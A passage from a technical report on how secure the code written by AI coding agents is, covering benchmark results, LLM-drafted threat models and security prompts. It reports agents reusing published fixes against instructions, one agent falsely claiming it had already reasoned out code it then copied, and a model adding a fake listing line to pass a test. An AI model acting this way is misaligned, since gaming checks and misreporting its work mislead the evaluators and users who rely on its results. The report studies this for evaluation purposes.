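| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 30% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |

(Endor Labs has since given Fable 5.1's security score as 36.9%, a difference of one task.)

The improvement is large. In June 2026, the best correct-and-secure rate on the leaderboard was 24.0%. Even so, more than half of Fable 5.1's working solutions were insecure. Haynes compares merging such code based on its functional tests to flipping a coin.

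These scores include an important correction for agents that reuse published fixes. Every SusVibes task has such a fix, which an agent can find or remember. In June, *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) reported 182 confirmed cases in which agents had reused an existing fix despite instructions to rely on their own reasoning. In 137 of them, the model had apparently recalled the fix from its training data. In most of the others, agents got the fix from the project's version history or the web. In six, the agent found a fixed copy in its workspace.

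One agent was supposed to rewrite part of Mako, a Python library for page templates. It found an installed copy in a testing folder, printed the repaired function, and copied it character for character. Before copying it, the agent wrote that the installed version confirmed an implementation it had already reasoned out, but the record of its work contained no earlier draft. In another task, the model reproduced a comment from the real repair about which file types a site may display "for security reasons", although nothing in the request would have led to that wording.

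The audit also found mistakes in the scoring. For Pillow, an image library, the old method allowed up to three failed tests. An agent's code failed two, including the security test, and still counted as secure. After both corrections, the security score of Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 23.5% to 14.5%, while the score of Codex with GPT-5.4 rose by 4.5 percentage points.

Recalled repairs can change the ranking. In *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot*, Compagna (2026) reports that Opus 5 would lead Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if recalled solutions counted, but Fable 5.1 leads by 37.4% to 32.4% without them. Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions, which probably explains why the model's functional score is so much lower than Fable 5.1's. The removal also makes the 57% in the table hard to compare with the other rows, since that figure leaves out the tasks the model seemed to remember.

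Counting recalled solutions overstates how well an agent will do on private code, where it has no published fix to remember. Removing them may understate it, because Endor Labs treats each removed solution as a failure, and the model might have solved some of those tasks without remembering the answer. The true rate for unfamiliar code of this kind may well lie between the two scores. The count also depends partly on judgement, because a language model decides which suspicious cases to confirm. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports that the system flagged 16 of GPT-6 Astra's solutions and confirmed none.

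Haynes points out that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra come from different companies and ran in different agent tools, yet almost the same share of their correct code was secure. He suggests that this reflects the difficulty of the problem more than a weakness of either model, but two similar numbers are weak evidence for that. There is clearer evidence that the agent tool affects the result. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 20.7% in Cursor and 14.5% in Claude Code. Fable 5.0 scored 19.6% in Claude Code and, according to Endor Labs, initially scored 29% in Cursor. A team should therefore test the combination of model and tool it uses.

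### What agents do when they get it right

Three of the tasks that only Fable 5.1 solved securely are examples of successfully inferring security requirements. Compagna checked that the agent had reached each solution independently.

The first was in Home Assistant, a home automation system whose web interface can show an error log. The log may contain sensitive data, but the original developers had published it as a static file, which anyone could request without logging in. Before its first edit, the agent read the code for the interface, the login checks and the static files, and noted that "static paths bypass the view auth check". It then served the log through a view, a kind of page where Home Assistant checks that the visitor has logged in.

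Here the agent found which part of the existing code already had a login check, rather than writing a new one. Similarly, many of the security defaults in Amplifying's April 2026 test of Claude Code and Codex came from the web framework. Good results in a framework that protects pages by default may not carry over to one that leaves protection to the programmer.

The second task was in html-sanitizer, which removes dangerous code from web pages. The original version cleaned the text before converting unusual characters to ordinary ones, so an attacker could write `<script>` in wide characters that got through the cleaning and then became a real tag. The agent converted the characters first. It also removed control characters, which the official repair did not do.

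The third was in the compiler for the Vyper programming language. When a program copied an array onto itself, the old code recorded the new length before copying the data, so later checks used the wrong length and let the program write outside the array. The agent read the code for about 90 turns before writing anything, then put the two steps in the safe order. Haynes notes that every functional test in the project passes with either order.

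A vendor chose these highlights, so they can't show how often careful reading leads to secure code. Wang and colleagues studied the question more systematically by marking three kinds of behaviour in records of agents' work on SusVibes: planning (naming a specific risk and what to do about it), coding (adding a protection) and testing (checking a security property). They also recorded whether each instance concerned the flaw that the hidden tests would check.

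On tasks that both models solved, GPT-5.6 Sol did more relevant planning, coding and testing than the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen, the less secure agent, was less than half as likely to plan and test effectively for the hidden risk. They then compared the secure and insecure solutions in 166 pieces of working code from GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how strongly each behaviour correlated with passing the security tests, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect one.

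| Behaviour | Correlation when it concerned the right flaw |
|---|---|
| Planning | 0.29 |
| Coding | 0.47 |
| Testing | 0.20 |

The correlation for coding is almost true by definition, since code that protects against the flaw will tend to pass a test for it. The correlations for planning and testing are modest. But the relationship disappeared when the researchers counted every security-related action, relevant or not. Security testing in general had a slightly negative correlation (−0.19) with success, perhaps because agents test more when a task is difficult. A long list of security checks in an agent's log is therefore not a sign that the code is secure.

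GPT-5.6 Sol also marked the models' work, including its own. Wang and colleagues hid the test results and the models' identities from it when it judged relevance, which helps, but they did not have people confirm its judgements.

### Training agents to infer the requirement

If relevant planning and testing help, training on them might produce more secure code. Wang and colleagues tried this with Qwen 3.5 35B, first training it on 1,648 successful examples of four tasks: writing features from ordinary requests, writing features with the weakness named, identifying the weakness from a request, and writing a test that distinguishes secure from vulnerable code.

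They then tried two kinds of further training. One gave the model a full reward for code that passed both sets of tests and half as much for code that only worked. The other gave detailed security hints to a copy of the model and trained the original, without the hints, to predict the same next words as the copy.

The clearest gains were on 78 SusVibes tasks that involved types of weakness absent from the training data. With hint-based training, the number of solutions that were both correct and secure rose from 6 (7.7%) to 15 (19.2%). Much of this gain came from the model getting better at finishing the task, as the number of working solutions also rose, from 16 to 30. The share of working solutions that were secure rose from 38% to 50%.

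On 100 tasks that the researchers built the same way as SusVibes, but from a separate collection of vulnerabilities, the rate rose only from 13.3% to 15.3%. Web applications written from scratch improved much more with reward-based training, from 18.5% to 33.9%. One reason may be that the model rarely received a full reward on tasks in existing codebases, so it had fewer successes to learn from.

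Examples of secure code alone were not enough. When the researchers trained the model only on solutions that had passed both sets of tests, it wrote more working code for the 100 tasks in existing codebases, but its correct-and-secure rate fell to 9.3%. Wang and colleagues think it learned to imitate how the features worked without learning why they were safe. A small difference over 100 tasks can't prove this, but the explanation fits the Django example, where the secure and insecure versions look almost the same to a reader who doesn't know about the attack.

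### Testing an agent on a team's own repairs

A team can apply the SusVibes method to its own private code, whose fixes a model is unlikely to have seen in training. The team needs perhaps 20 or 30 vulnerabilities that it has already fixed and has tests for. For each one, a developer returns to the version before the fix and removes the feature that contained the flaw. Someone who doesn't know about the flaw then writes the ticket requesting that feature, because anyone who knows will find it hard not to hint at the flaw.

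The team should remove the version history, delete installed copies of the project and block the network so that the agent cannot find the repair. Wang and colleagues forbade retrieval through git after noticing agents searching online for the original patches. Before evaluating the agent, the team should also run its tests on the vulnerable and repaired versions. An engineer should read any solution that fails a security test, in case the test rejects a secure design that the team had not anticipated.

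Running each task in four versions separates specification failures from capability failures. The first version is the plain ticket. The second adds a general reminder about security, the third names the type of weakness, and the fourth states the requirement itself, such as "a failed login must take the same time whether or not the account exists". If the agent succeeds with the plain ticket, it inferred the requirement. If it succeeds only with the fourth version, the specification was at fault, and the team knows what its tickets need to include. If it fails even with the fourth, the agent isn't capable of meeting the requirement.

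Each version of the ticket needs several runs. The team should also count working solutions separately, since an instruction that makes the code safer may break the feature. Suppose an agent produces 20 working solutions from 25 plain tickets, and 6 of them are secure. With the requirements written out, 18 work and 15 are secure. That is two fewer working solutions and nine more secure ones, and the team can use those numbers to decide whether writing the requirements is worth the effort.

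## Drafting the threat model, by people or by a model

Wang and colleagues found that coding agents can often name the right category of weakness but miss the specific threat. A threat model written before the code can list those threats. The procedure for writing one is well established, and a language model can now attempt most of its steps.

### The procedure, applied to a public download page

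Adam Shostack, who wrote a widely used textbook on threat modelling, organises the work around four questions. Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give them in *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*: what are we building, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good enough job?

Suppose a company puts the function `get_file(name)` from earlier behind a web page where customers log in to download their invoices. The team first draws the system, with an arrow wherever data moves, and marks the trust boundaries. Here the main one is between the customer's browser and the company's server.

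```
               trust boundary
                     |
customer's browser <-|-> download program <--- /srv/files/ (invoices)
                     |          |
                     |          +------------> access log
                     |
                     |     rest of the disk (configuration, passwords)
```

The rest of the disk belongs in the drawing because the program's account has permission to read it. No arrow connects the program to it, because nobody intends the program to read it. A drawing of only the intended flows would make path traversal easy to miss.

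The team then goes through the drawing with STRIDE. Verreydt and colleagues use a table from Shostack's textbook that shows which threats to consider for each kind of element:

| Element | Threats to consider |
|---|---|
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation |
| Program | All six |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |

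One outside party, one program, three flows and three stores produce 2 + 6 + 9 + 9 = 26 questions. Most take a few seconds to answer. "Could someone tamper with the access log?" takes longer, because a visitor might add a false entry by putting a line break in a file name.

Anthropic's *threat-model*, a set of instructions for drafting threat models with an AI agent, includes a test for each entry. If patching one line of code would make the entry disappear, it's a vulnerability, not a threat. For example, "`get_file` doesn't check for `../`" is a vulnerability. The corresponding threat, "A visitor obtains a file from outside the folder", stays on the list after the fix because a later change could bring the flaw back.

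Finally, the team ranks the threats and decides what to do about each. A simple method is to score each threat's likelihood and impact from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. The scores are rough judgements, but they help the team decide what to deal with first.

The finished threat model for the invoice page might look like this:

| Part | Content | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| System | Customers log in and download their own invoices | Documented |
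| Assets | Invoices, the database password, the access log | Owner confirmed |
| Adversaries | Anyone on the internet, including customers, sending any file name | Assumed |
| Trust boundary | Between the browser and the download program | Inferred from code |
| Assumptions | The login service identifies customers correctly | Documented |
| | Each invoice belongs to one customer | Owner confirmed |
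| | The administrators are honest | Assumed |
| Accepted risk | A flood of requests may slow the page. Invoices also go out by email, so this is only a nuisance. The head of billing accepts it unless the emails stop. | Owner confirmed |
| Open question | May an accountant download invoices for several clients? | Not yet answered |

| Threat | STRIDE | Likelihood × impact | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
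| A visitor obtains a file from outside the folder, such as the one with the database password | Information disclosure, elevation of privilege | 3 × 3 = 9 | Resolve the name to its full path and refuse anything outside the folder |
| A customer obtains another customer's invoice by changing its number | Information disclosure | 3 × 3 = 9 | Check that the invoice belongs to the logged-in customer |
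| Someone logs in with a stolen password | Spoofing | 2 × 2 = 4 | Require a second login factor |
| After a leak, the company can't show who downloaded what | Repudiation | 2 × 2 = 4 | Log the customer, file and time |
| Someone on the network reads or alters an invoice in transit | Information disclosure, tampering | 1 × 3 = 3 | Serve the page over an encrypted connection |
| A visitor adds false entries to the log | Tampering | 2 × 1 = 2 | Remove line breaks before logging |
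| A visitor floods the page with requests | Denial of service | 2 × 1 = 2 | Accept |

This already affects how to write the code. `get_file(name)` receives only a file name, so it can't check whose invoice it is returning. The program also has to pass in the customer's identity.

The "Basis" column is adapted from Apache Magpie (2026), the threat model of an open-source project that helps software maintainers use AI agents. Its tags show whether a claim is documented, confirmed by a maintainer, assumed, or inferred from the code. The project's rules forbid using an inferred claim to close a vulnerability report.

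### People draft and a model criticises

The Norwegian energy company Equinor tells its developers, "Don't use AI to generate your threat models." Equinor's *AI-Assisted Threat Modeling* gives two main reasons: the value of the exercise comes from the team thinking through the system together, and an AI that didn't build the system and doesn't understand its context "will confidently miss what matters".

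Equinor's example workflow starts with a group session on an online whiteboard. The team then transfers the result to Threat Dragon, a threat-modelling tool that saves it in a machine-readable file, and the team stores that file with the source code. Developers use GitHub Copilot only after this, to challenge the threat model, discuss attacks and suggest updates. When the code changes, they ask Copilot whether the changes affect the threat model.

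The argument about context is weaker than it looks, partly because Equinor also asks teams to document how they operate the system, who has access to what, and which data is sensitive, so that Copilot can give better answers. A team that has done this has given the model much of the context it lacked. The argument about thinking together doesn't depend on how good the model is. If the billing team has argued over whether accountants may download their clients' invoices, its members are more likely to notice when a later feature breaks the rule.

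People who write their own list before they see the model's can also compare the two and find what is missing from each. But this takes time, since several people have to attend the session and somebody has to keep the file up to date.

### A model drafts and people edit

OpenAI uses the opposite order in Codex Security, an agent that scans a repository for vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, a model first summarises the repository's architecture and security entry points and classifies its type. Codex Security then runs specialised extractors and merges the results into a project overview, which serves as the threat model for the scan.

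OpenAI recommends that this overview cover untrusted inputs, trust boundaries, assumptions about authentication, sensitive data and privileged actions, and the areas the team wants reviewed first. OpenAI's sample is only four sentences long and begins, "Public API for account changes. Accepts JSON requests and file uploads."

The team can edit the draft, and its edits affect where later scans search and how they rank findings. OpenAI says that Codex Security can also refine the threat model when a user changes a finding's criticality. For the invoice page, the most valuable edit might be to add the sentence "Each invoice is confidential to one customer."

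In its launch announcement, OpenAI lists a path traversal flaw in two download functions among the vulnerabilities Codex Security found in open-source software. So the tool can find the kind of flaw that the file function has. But the announcement doesn't compare scans with edited and unedited threat models, so it doesn't show how much the edits help.

OpenAI tells teams to edit the threat model if findings appear in unexpected places or are missing from areas they care about. Unexpected findings are easy to notice, but only someone who already had a threat in mind will notice that findings about it are missing.

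When the owner of the system is available, Anthropic's instructions recommend that the agent draft a threat model from the code, which takes about five to ten minutes, and then interview the owner about it. The agent lists the questions it couldn't answer from the code and uses them as prompts for the interview. Afterwards, it lists anything the owner said that it couldn't verify in the code. For example, if the owner says that customers can see only their own invoices and the agent can't find a check that enforces this, a developer should look for the missing check.

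### What code can and can't reveal about trust

One objection to drafting a threat model from code is that a model can recover what the code trusts, but not what it ought to trust. `get_file` opens any file for anyone who requests it. A model might accurately describe this as "every visitor may download every file in the folder". That would be a reasonable rule for product manuals, but for invoices it would record the flaw as a design decision. A scanner that used this description as context could classify a real leak as expected behaviour.

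But code often contains clues to what its developers intended. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn't Include a SAST Report* (2026) says that the system starts with the repository's architecture, trust boundaries and intended behaviour. It adds that the hardest vulnerabilities usually occur when code appears to enforce a security check that doesn't guarantee the property it should. The faulty filter that deletes only the first `../` is one example, and it still shows that somebody wanted to keep visitors inside the folder. Similarly, if nine pages check who owns an invoice and a tenth doesn't, a model can reasonably suspect a mistake.

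Documents can fill some of the remaining gaps. If a data classification marks invoices as confidential, the model can infer that the missing check matters. But if neither the code nor the documents contain the rule, somebody has to supply it.

The objection is therefore strongest for rules that people know but haven't written down. Anthropic seems to agree, since its instructions recommend an interview when "the risk lives in business logic the code doesn't show". Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) calls the interview optional, but says it adds context the model can't get from the code or documents.

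Apache Magpie is a project that has settled such questions. Of the 36 security properties it claims, 27 rest on its documents and nine on a maintainer's confirmation, while none still rests on inference alone. One question was whether to plan for an attacker who gets a malicious change into the main branch. The repository's settings require automated checks but not a second person's approval. A maintainer confirmed that this leaves the attack possible, so it stays in the threat model. A model could have read the setting, but a maintainer had to say that the project accepts this for now, while part of it is still changing quickly.

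### A model drafts and nobody checks

The team can also leave the draft as it is, which may be common because it requires no decision. OpenAI's instructions, which skills.sh's *threat-model* reproduces, have ordinary scans build their own threat models. If nobody reviews the result, the AI model's guesses about trust determine what the scanner looks for.

Such drafts can look better than they are. On his blog, Shostack + Friends, Shostack criticised an AI-written threat model that accompanied a published prompt for auditing code. He called it bad and based on dated information, but "exactly credible enough to convince a non-expert that it's fine". Part of his complaint was a disagreement about method, because the threat model started with assets and attackers instead of the four questions.

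Verreydt and colleagues give examples of what an unchecked draft might contain, taken from AI-generated threats to systems that use face recognition. One specific and useful threat was that an attacker might hold up a high-quality photograph of the legitimate user. Another was a generic warning about brute-force attacks, with the usual advice to limit attempts and lock accounts. STRIDE-GPT, a threat-modeling tool, listed "log all successful and failed authentication attempts" as a threat, though it is a countermeasure. Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful description identifies the design flaw, proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system.

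An unchecked draft is easier to justify when there is nobody to ask about the system. Anthropic recommends drafting the threat model from code alone for inherited systems and third-party software. The open questions stay in the document so that later readers can see what nobody confirmed.

### How many known flaws a model anticipates

Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results, in *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*. They tested ThreMoLIA, a tool they developed with Ericsson. It gives a language model the system's design documents and catalogues of threats, then uses another model-based step to remove invented threats. They used GPT-5 and compared the results with those of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which derives threats from a diagram by fixed rules.

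They applied both tools to two deliberately vulnerable applications made for security training: AzureGoat, a cloud application with 7 known vulnerabilities, and VulnBank, a banking application with 63. People prepared the architecture and data-flow diagrams. Neither tool received the list of vulnerabilities. An expert then counted a vulnerability as covered if at least one threat described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

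| Application | Tool and material | Vulnerabilities covered |
|---|---|---|
| AzureGoat | ThreMoLIA | 7 of 7 |
| AzureGoat | Microsoft's tool | 4 of 7 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, without extra documentation | 46 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, some documentation | 54 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, more documentation | 52 of 63 |
| VulnBank | ThreMoLIA, the two documented versions combined | 58 of 63 |
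| VulnBank | Microsoft's tool | 35 of 63 |

The gain from 46 to 54 suggests that documents supply some of what a drawing leaves out, though adding still more didn't help by itself. Part of ThreMoLIA's lead comes from VulnBank's AI customer support feature, where Microsoft's tool missed all 10 vulnerabilities and the best ThreMoLIA versions covered them all. Without those 10, the combined version still leads 48 to 35 out of 53.

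The study has several important weaknesses:

- It didn't count false alarms, so a tool that listed every threat in a textbook could do very well. Adamov and colleagues argue that a threat with no matching vulnerability may still be valid, which is true, but somebody has to read them all.
- The researchers evaluated their own tool, and matching threats to vulnerabilities required judgement.
- Both applications are public, so GPT-5 may have seen them in training. The researchers changed the names, but a model might still recognise the design.
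- People drew the diagrams. The results therefore don't show whether a model can work out the components and data flows from code.

Models did worse in comparisons with human threat models. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 56 threat models that six tools generated for two complex applications with biometric authentication. It compared them with four baselines representing the work of novices and experts. The generated threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall, especially on expert-level threats. How a tool prompted its model mattered about as much as the model's reasoning ability.

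That benchmark used software to match threats by the similarity of their wording, so it may have missed some equivalent ones. The models are also older than current ones. Still, the difference from the ThreMoLIA results is plausible, because training applications deliberately contain well-known flaws, while experts tend to contribute threats that depend on the details of a system.

Two other studies found a similar shortfall. Zelenskiy and Sadovykh (2025), in *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs*, tested o1, o3 and Claude Sonnet on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models found plausible threats, including some missing from the reference lists, but their output lacked the depth and reliability of expert threat models. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) compared STRIDE-GPT's output with a catalogue of 48 threats to a protocol for payments by AI agents. STRIDE-GPT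 at least partly covered 32 and missed 16.

A threat model describes where a system is weak, so some teams may prefer to draft it with a small language model they can run on their own computers. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested eight relatively small open models in 52 configurations. The task was only to assign STRIDE categories to six threats to 5G networks. Larger models generally did better, but not well enough for reliable threat modelling, and training on security or telecommunications material didn't consistently help.

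### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

If a model drafts the threat model, people have to recognise the threats that don't apply. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) reports a pilot experiment that tested this with 41 master's students. Each student read about two software tasks, updating a GitHub repository and deploying software on Kubernetes, and judged ten possible threats to each. Half the threats were realistic and half were bogus. Some students received a data-flow diagram, some had to consult GPT-3.5, some did both and some did neither.

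| Help available | Realistic threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 14.7 |
| Both | 8.1 | 7.4 | 10.7 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages. Students who used GPT-3.5 without a diagram recognised more of the realistic threats but also accepted more bogus ones, so their overall accuracy was about the same as that of students with no help. Students who had both GPT-3.5 and a diagram did little better than the 10 correct judgements expected by chance.

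All 21 students who used GPT-3.5 accepted its first answer, and most of them knew little about security. The groups were small and the model is long out of date, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how a professional team would do with a current model. The habit of accepting the first answer may be harder to change, and it would be a serious problem if the same people had to correct a model's draft.

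The experiment measured only how people judge threats on a list. The students couldn't add any that the list lacked.

### Why approval doesn't reveal omissions

An expert who approves every threat in a draft has shown that the listed threats are relevant (precision), but not that the draft includes all the relevant threats (recall). If the invoice page's threat model listed only the stolen password and the flood of requests, an expert could approve both, and the company would still have no plan to stop customers from reading each other's invoices.

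In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) had five models draft security requirements for a cyber range, a platform on which people practise attacks and defences. The researchers wrote seven security objectives and eight stakeholder needs, then gave them, with a description of the architecture, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2, Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.1 and Perplexity's Sonar. The models produced 84 requirements in total, which the researchers merged by hand into 27.

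Five security experts then rated each requirement, giving 135 ratings per criterion:

| Rating | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| Necessary | 98.5% |
| Clear | 87.4% |
| Complete | 85.2% |
| Feasible | 78.5% |
| Testable | 44.4% |
| Reject | 0.7% |

These scores are high, except for testability. But nine of the 27 requirements were each proposed by only one model. Only Gemini proposed the ones on managing login sessions, storing passwords and keys, and installing security updates. If the researchers had used GPT-5.2 alone, at least eight of the final requirements would have been missing. The experts might well have approved the shorter list too, because nothing on it would have been wrong.

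The published list omits a requirement on availability, which concerns keeping the platform running. Kimi generated one, but the researchers removed it because none of their seven objectives mentioned availability. Denial of service, which is an attack on availability, is one of the six STRIDE threats. The researchers call the final set reasonably complete because it covers the stated objectives and needs, but that test can't detect a gap in the objectives. The 85.2% rating for completeness can't reveal one either, since the experts were judging individual requirements.

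To estimate what a draft is missing, a team needs a second list that doesn't come from it. This can be a list of known vulnerabilities, as in the ThreMoLIA study, or an expert's own threat model. Neither is complete. Adamov and colleagues point out that experts disagree and overlook threats, and a list of known vulnerabilities leaves out those nobody has found. *ThreMoLIA* (2025), an earlier paper on the tool, noted that there was no agreed benchmark for judging a threat model.

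Running the same model twice is a poor substitute. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by making two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. If the catches have *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish, with *m* in common, the estimated total is *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*. ThreMoLIA's two documented versions for VulnBank covered 54 and 52 vulnerabilities, and 58 between them, so 48 were in both. Together the two versions missed five vulnerabilities, but the formula gives a total of 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5, which suggests that they missed almost none.

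The estimate is too low because it assumes the two catches are independent, when a model is likely to miss the same things each time. *ThreatForest* (2026) warns of a similar problem when one language model judges another's work, since both may have the same blind spots. A different model is a better source for the second list, as the cyber-range study suggests, and a person who knows the business may be better still.

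Checking the model's draft threat model for the invoice page would take less than an hour. Before anyone opens the draft, a developer and someone from billing each spend 20 minutes writing down what could go wrong. They then look for their threats in the draft. If they list ten serious threats between them and the draft contains seven, it omits 30% of the threats that two informed people could think of quickly. The team should add the other three and ask why they were missing. If all three concern who may see which invoice, the team probably needs to give the model the company's access rules.

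Maintainers can also test a draft threat model against past reports. Apache Magpie's maintainers used their draft to classify about 40 old issues, code changes and scanner alerts, without looking at how the project had handled them. They had to narrow three claims because the draft would have dismissed problems that the project had fixed. New reports that don't fit exactly one category are labeled `MODEL-GAP`, and a person decides what to do with them.

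## Asking for security in the prompt

Many developers will never write a threat model before they ask for code. It is much easier to add a sentence to the request asking the model to make the code secure. SusVibes can't show how much that sentence helps, because all the agents in its main experiments received one. *BaxBench* (2025) allows that comparison because it gave models the same tasks with and without a security reminder.

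### BaxBench and its three prompts

BaxBench tests models on writing a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 14 environments (a programming language plus a web framework). The evaluator starts each finished program and sends it normal requests to see whether it works. It then attacks the program with real exploits and counts it as insecure if any succeed.

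Every task comes with three prompts. If the invoice download page from earlier were a BaxBench task, they would look roughly like this:

- The plain request describes the web addresses the program must answer and what it should return.
- The general reminder adds an instruction to follow security best practices.
- The named-weakness reminder adds a list of the weaknesses that the exploits will test, such as path traversal.

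In the first results, from 2025, OpenAI's o1 produced working code for 62% of tasks, the highest share of any model. On average, the researchers could exploit about half of each model's working programs. According to the *BaxBench* website, the best model's solutions were both correct and secure only 38% of the time. The general reminder helped reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, but made no significant difference to the others.

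Models have improved since then. The table shows the published BaxBench figures for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Prompt | Functionally correct | Correct and secure | Secure share of correct code | Working but insecure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% | 30.1% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% | 18.6% |
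| Named-weakness reminder | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% | 12.3% |

The general reminder raises the correct-and-secure rate by 10 percentage points. Naming the weaknesses adds another 2.5, so the general reminder accounts for 80% of the total gain.

The secure share of correct code makes the last step look better than it is. It rises from 78% to 85%, but partly because fewer programs work at all. Out of 392 tasks, naming the weaknesses gives about 10 more solutions that are both correct and secure, and about 15 fewer that work. (These are net changes. Individual programs may have moved in other directions.)

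A broken program may be better than an insecure one, but only if somebody tests the function that broke. If a download page returns an error, the developer will notice and try again, whereas a page that leaks other customers' invoices can look normal.

### Why developers can't use the named-weakness reminder

The people who wrote BaxBench's exploits know which weaknesses to list, but a developer with a new feature has no such list. Someone who already knows that an attacker will put `../` in the file name has done much of the threat modelling. A team with a threat model can name the weaknesses it found, but not those missing from the threat model.

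Naming the weaknesses in the reminder also makes the score harder to generalize. A model told which weaknesses will be tested can concentrate on those, and the exploits don't test whether it neglected everything else.

Security prompts are still useful for diagnosing why a model writes insecure code. About 15% of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs were insecure even when the prompt named the relevant types of weakness. Many of these are probably capability failures, although the SusVibes experiments showed that naming a weakness doesn't specify everything a model must do.

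### Asking a model to list the risks first

A developer who can't name the weaknesses could have a model guess them from the request. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, tested a tool called BRACE that does this in three steps:

1. A model reads the request and lists CWE types that could plausibly arise. It doesn't see the benchmark's answer.
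2. BRACE discards any type that isn't in the official catalogue, then looks up the official description and countermeasures for the rest.
3. BRACE adds this material to the request, and the coding model writes the program.

Xu and colleagues ran it on the 308 BaxBench tasks in Python, JavaScript and Go, with Gemma 4 31B, a mid-sized open model from Google, as the coding model. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

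| Prompt | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of correct code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 203 | 104 | 51% |
| General reminder | 199 | 115 | 58% |
| BRACE | 191 | 130 | 68% |

BRACE produced 15 more correct and secure solutions than the general reminder, but eight fewer working solutions overall. Twelve of those 15 were in Go, two were in Python and one was in JavaScript, so the benefit may depend heavily on the language.

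Another experiment shows that the risks named in the prompt have to be relevant to the task. Xu and colleagues gave four small open models short tasks from CyberNative, a collection of coding requests that tend to produce vulnerable code, and had a small judge model label each result safe or unsafe. The models wrote safe code 91.2% of the time with BRACE and 44.2% of the time with randomly chosen CWE types. When the prompt contained only the numbers and names of the relevant types, the rate was still 88.0%, so the models apparently already knew the countermeasures.

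This seems to contradict SusVibes, where telling an agent the true CWE type barely helped, but CyberNative's tasks are short. Naming a weakness such as "buffer overflow" practically identifies the faulty line in a ten-line function, which it can't do in a large codebase.

Safety peaked with about three to five CWE entries in the prompt and fell below 40% for C++ with 100 entries. Pasting a whole catalogue into a prompt is therefore likely to make the generated code less safe.

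#### Hints from the coding model itself

In *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws*, Yan, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) asked each model to list five likely vulnerabilities before it wrote any code, then included that model's own list in the coding prompt. They tested eight older models on three sets of Python tasks and checked the code with CodeQL.

On average, the share of programs with the weakness the task targeted fell by only 1.9 percentage points. GPT-4o did much better, with its rate falling from 15.0% to 2.6% on the largest set, but GPT-3.5's rate rose from 12.4% to 22.3% on another set.

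Much of the difference came from the quality of the hints. GPT-4o's list included the right weakness for 765 of the 1,071 tasks in the largest set, and its failure rate on those tasks fell from 14.0% to 0.4%. On the other 306, it fell from 17.6% to 8.2%. Hints from weaker models often covered the wrong risks or described the right ones inaccurately. The study didn't test whether the programs worked, so it can't show how often the hints broke them.

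#### Retrieved records and self-written tests

In *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, Al Mamun and Uddin (2026) give the model a list of risks and a way to check its work. Their system, SecGent, searches 944 CWE records for the five most relevant to a task.

The search is hard because a request to "store header values" shares few words with a catalogue entry about response splitting. SecGent therefore has a model rewrite the records in developers' vocabulary and sketch an insecure solution to use in the search query. This method placed the correct type in the top five for 89.1% of tasks, compared with 47.1% for a direct search.

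SecGent has a model write one functional test and one security test before any code exists. The coding model doesn't see the tests. If its program fails one, it gets the error messages and up to two attempts to repair the program. SecGent keeps a repair only if the program now passes a test it failed before and still passes any test it passed before.

Al Mamun and Uddin tested this on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 short tasks in five languages, each with functional and security tests. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the correct-and-secure rate was 81.2% for the plain request, 89.4% with SecGent's CWE records, and 92.1% after repairs. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the records, before the tests had any effect. One solution can take nine model calls instead of one, which seems reasonable for a login page but excessive for a script that renames photographs.

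The self-written tests mainly helped fix code that didn't work. Across five models, repairs turned 71 failed programs into correct and secure ones, and 66 of those hadn't worked before. But repairs also spoiled 11 good programs. A model that writes its own tests can get a requirement wrong and then enforce it. In one case, a model wrote a test that wrongly required a directory listing to include the directory's own name, and the coding model added a fake line to the listing to pass it.

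### How security instructions break working code

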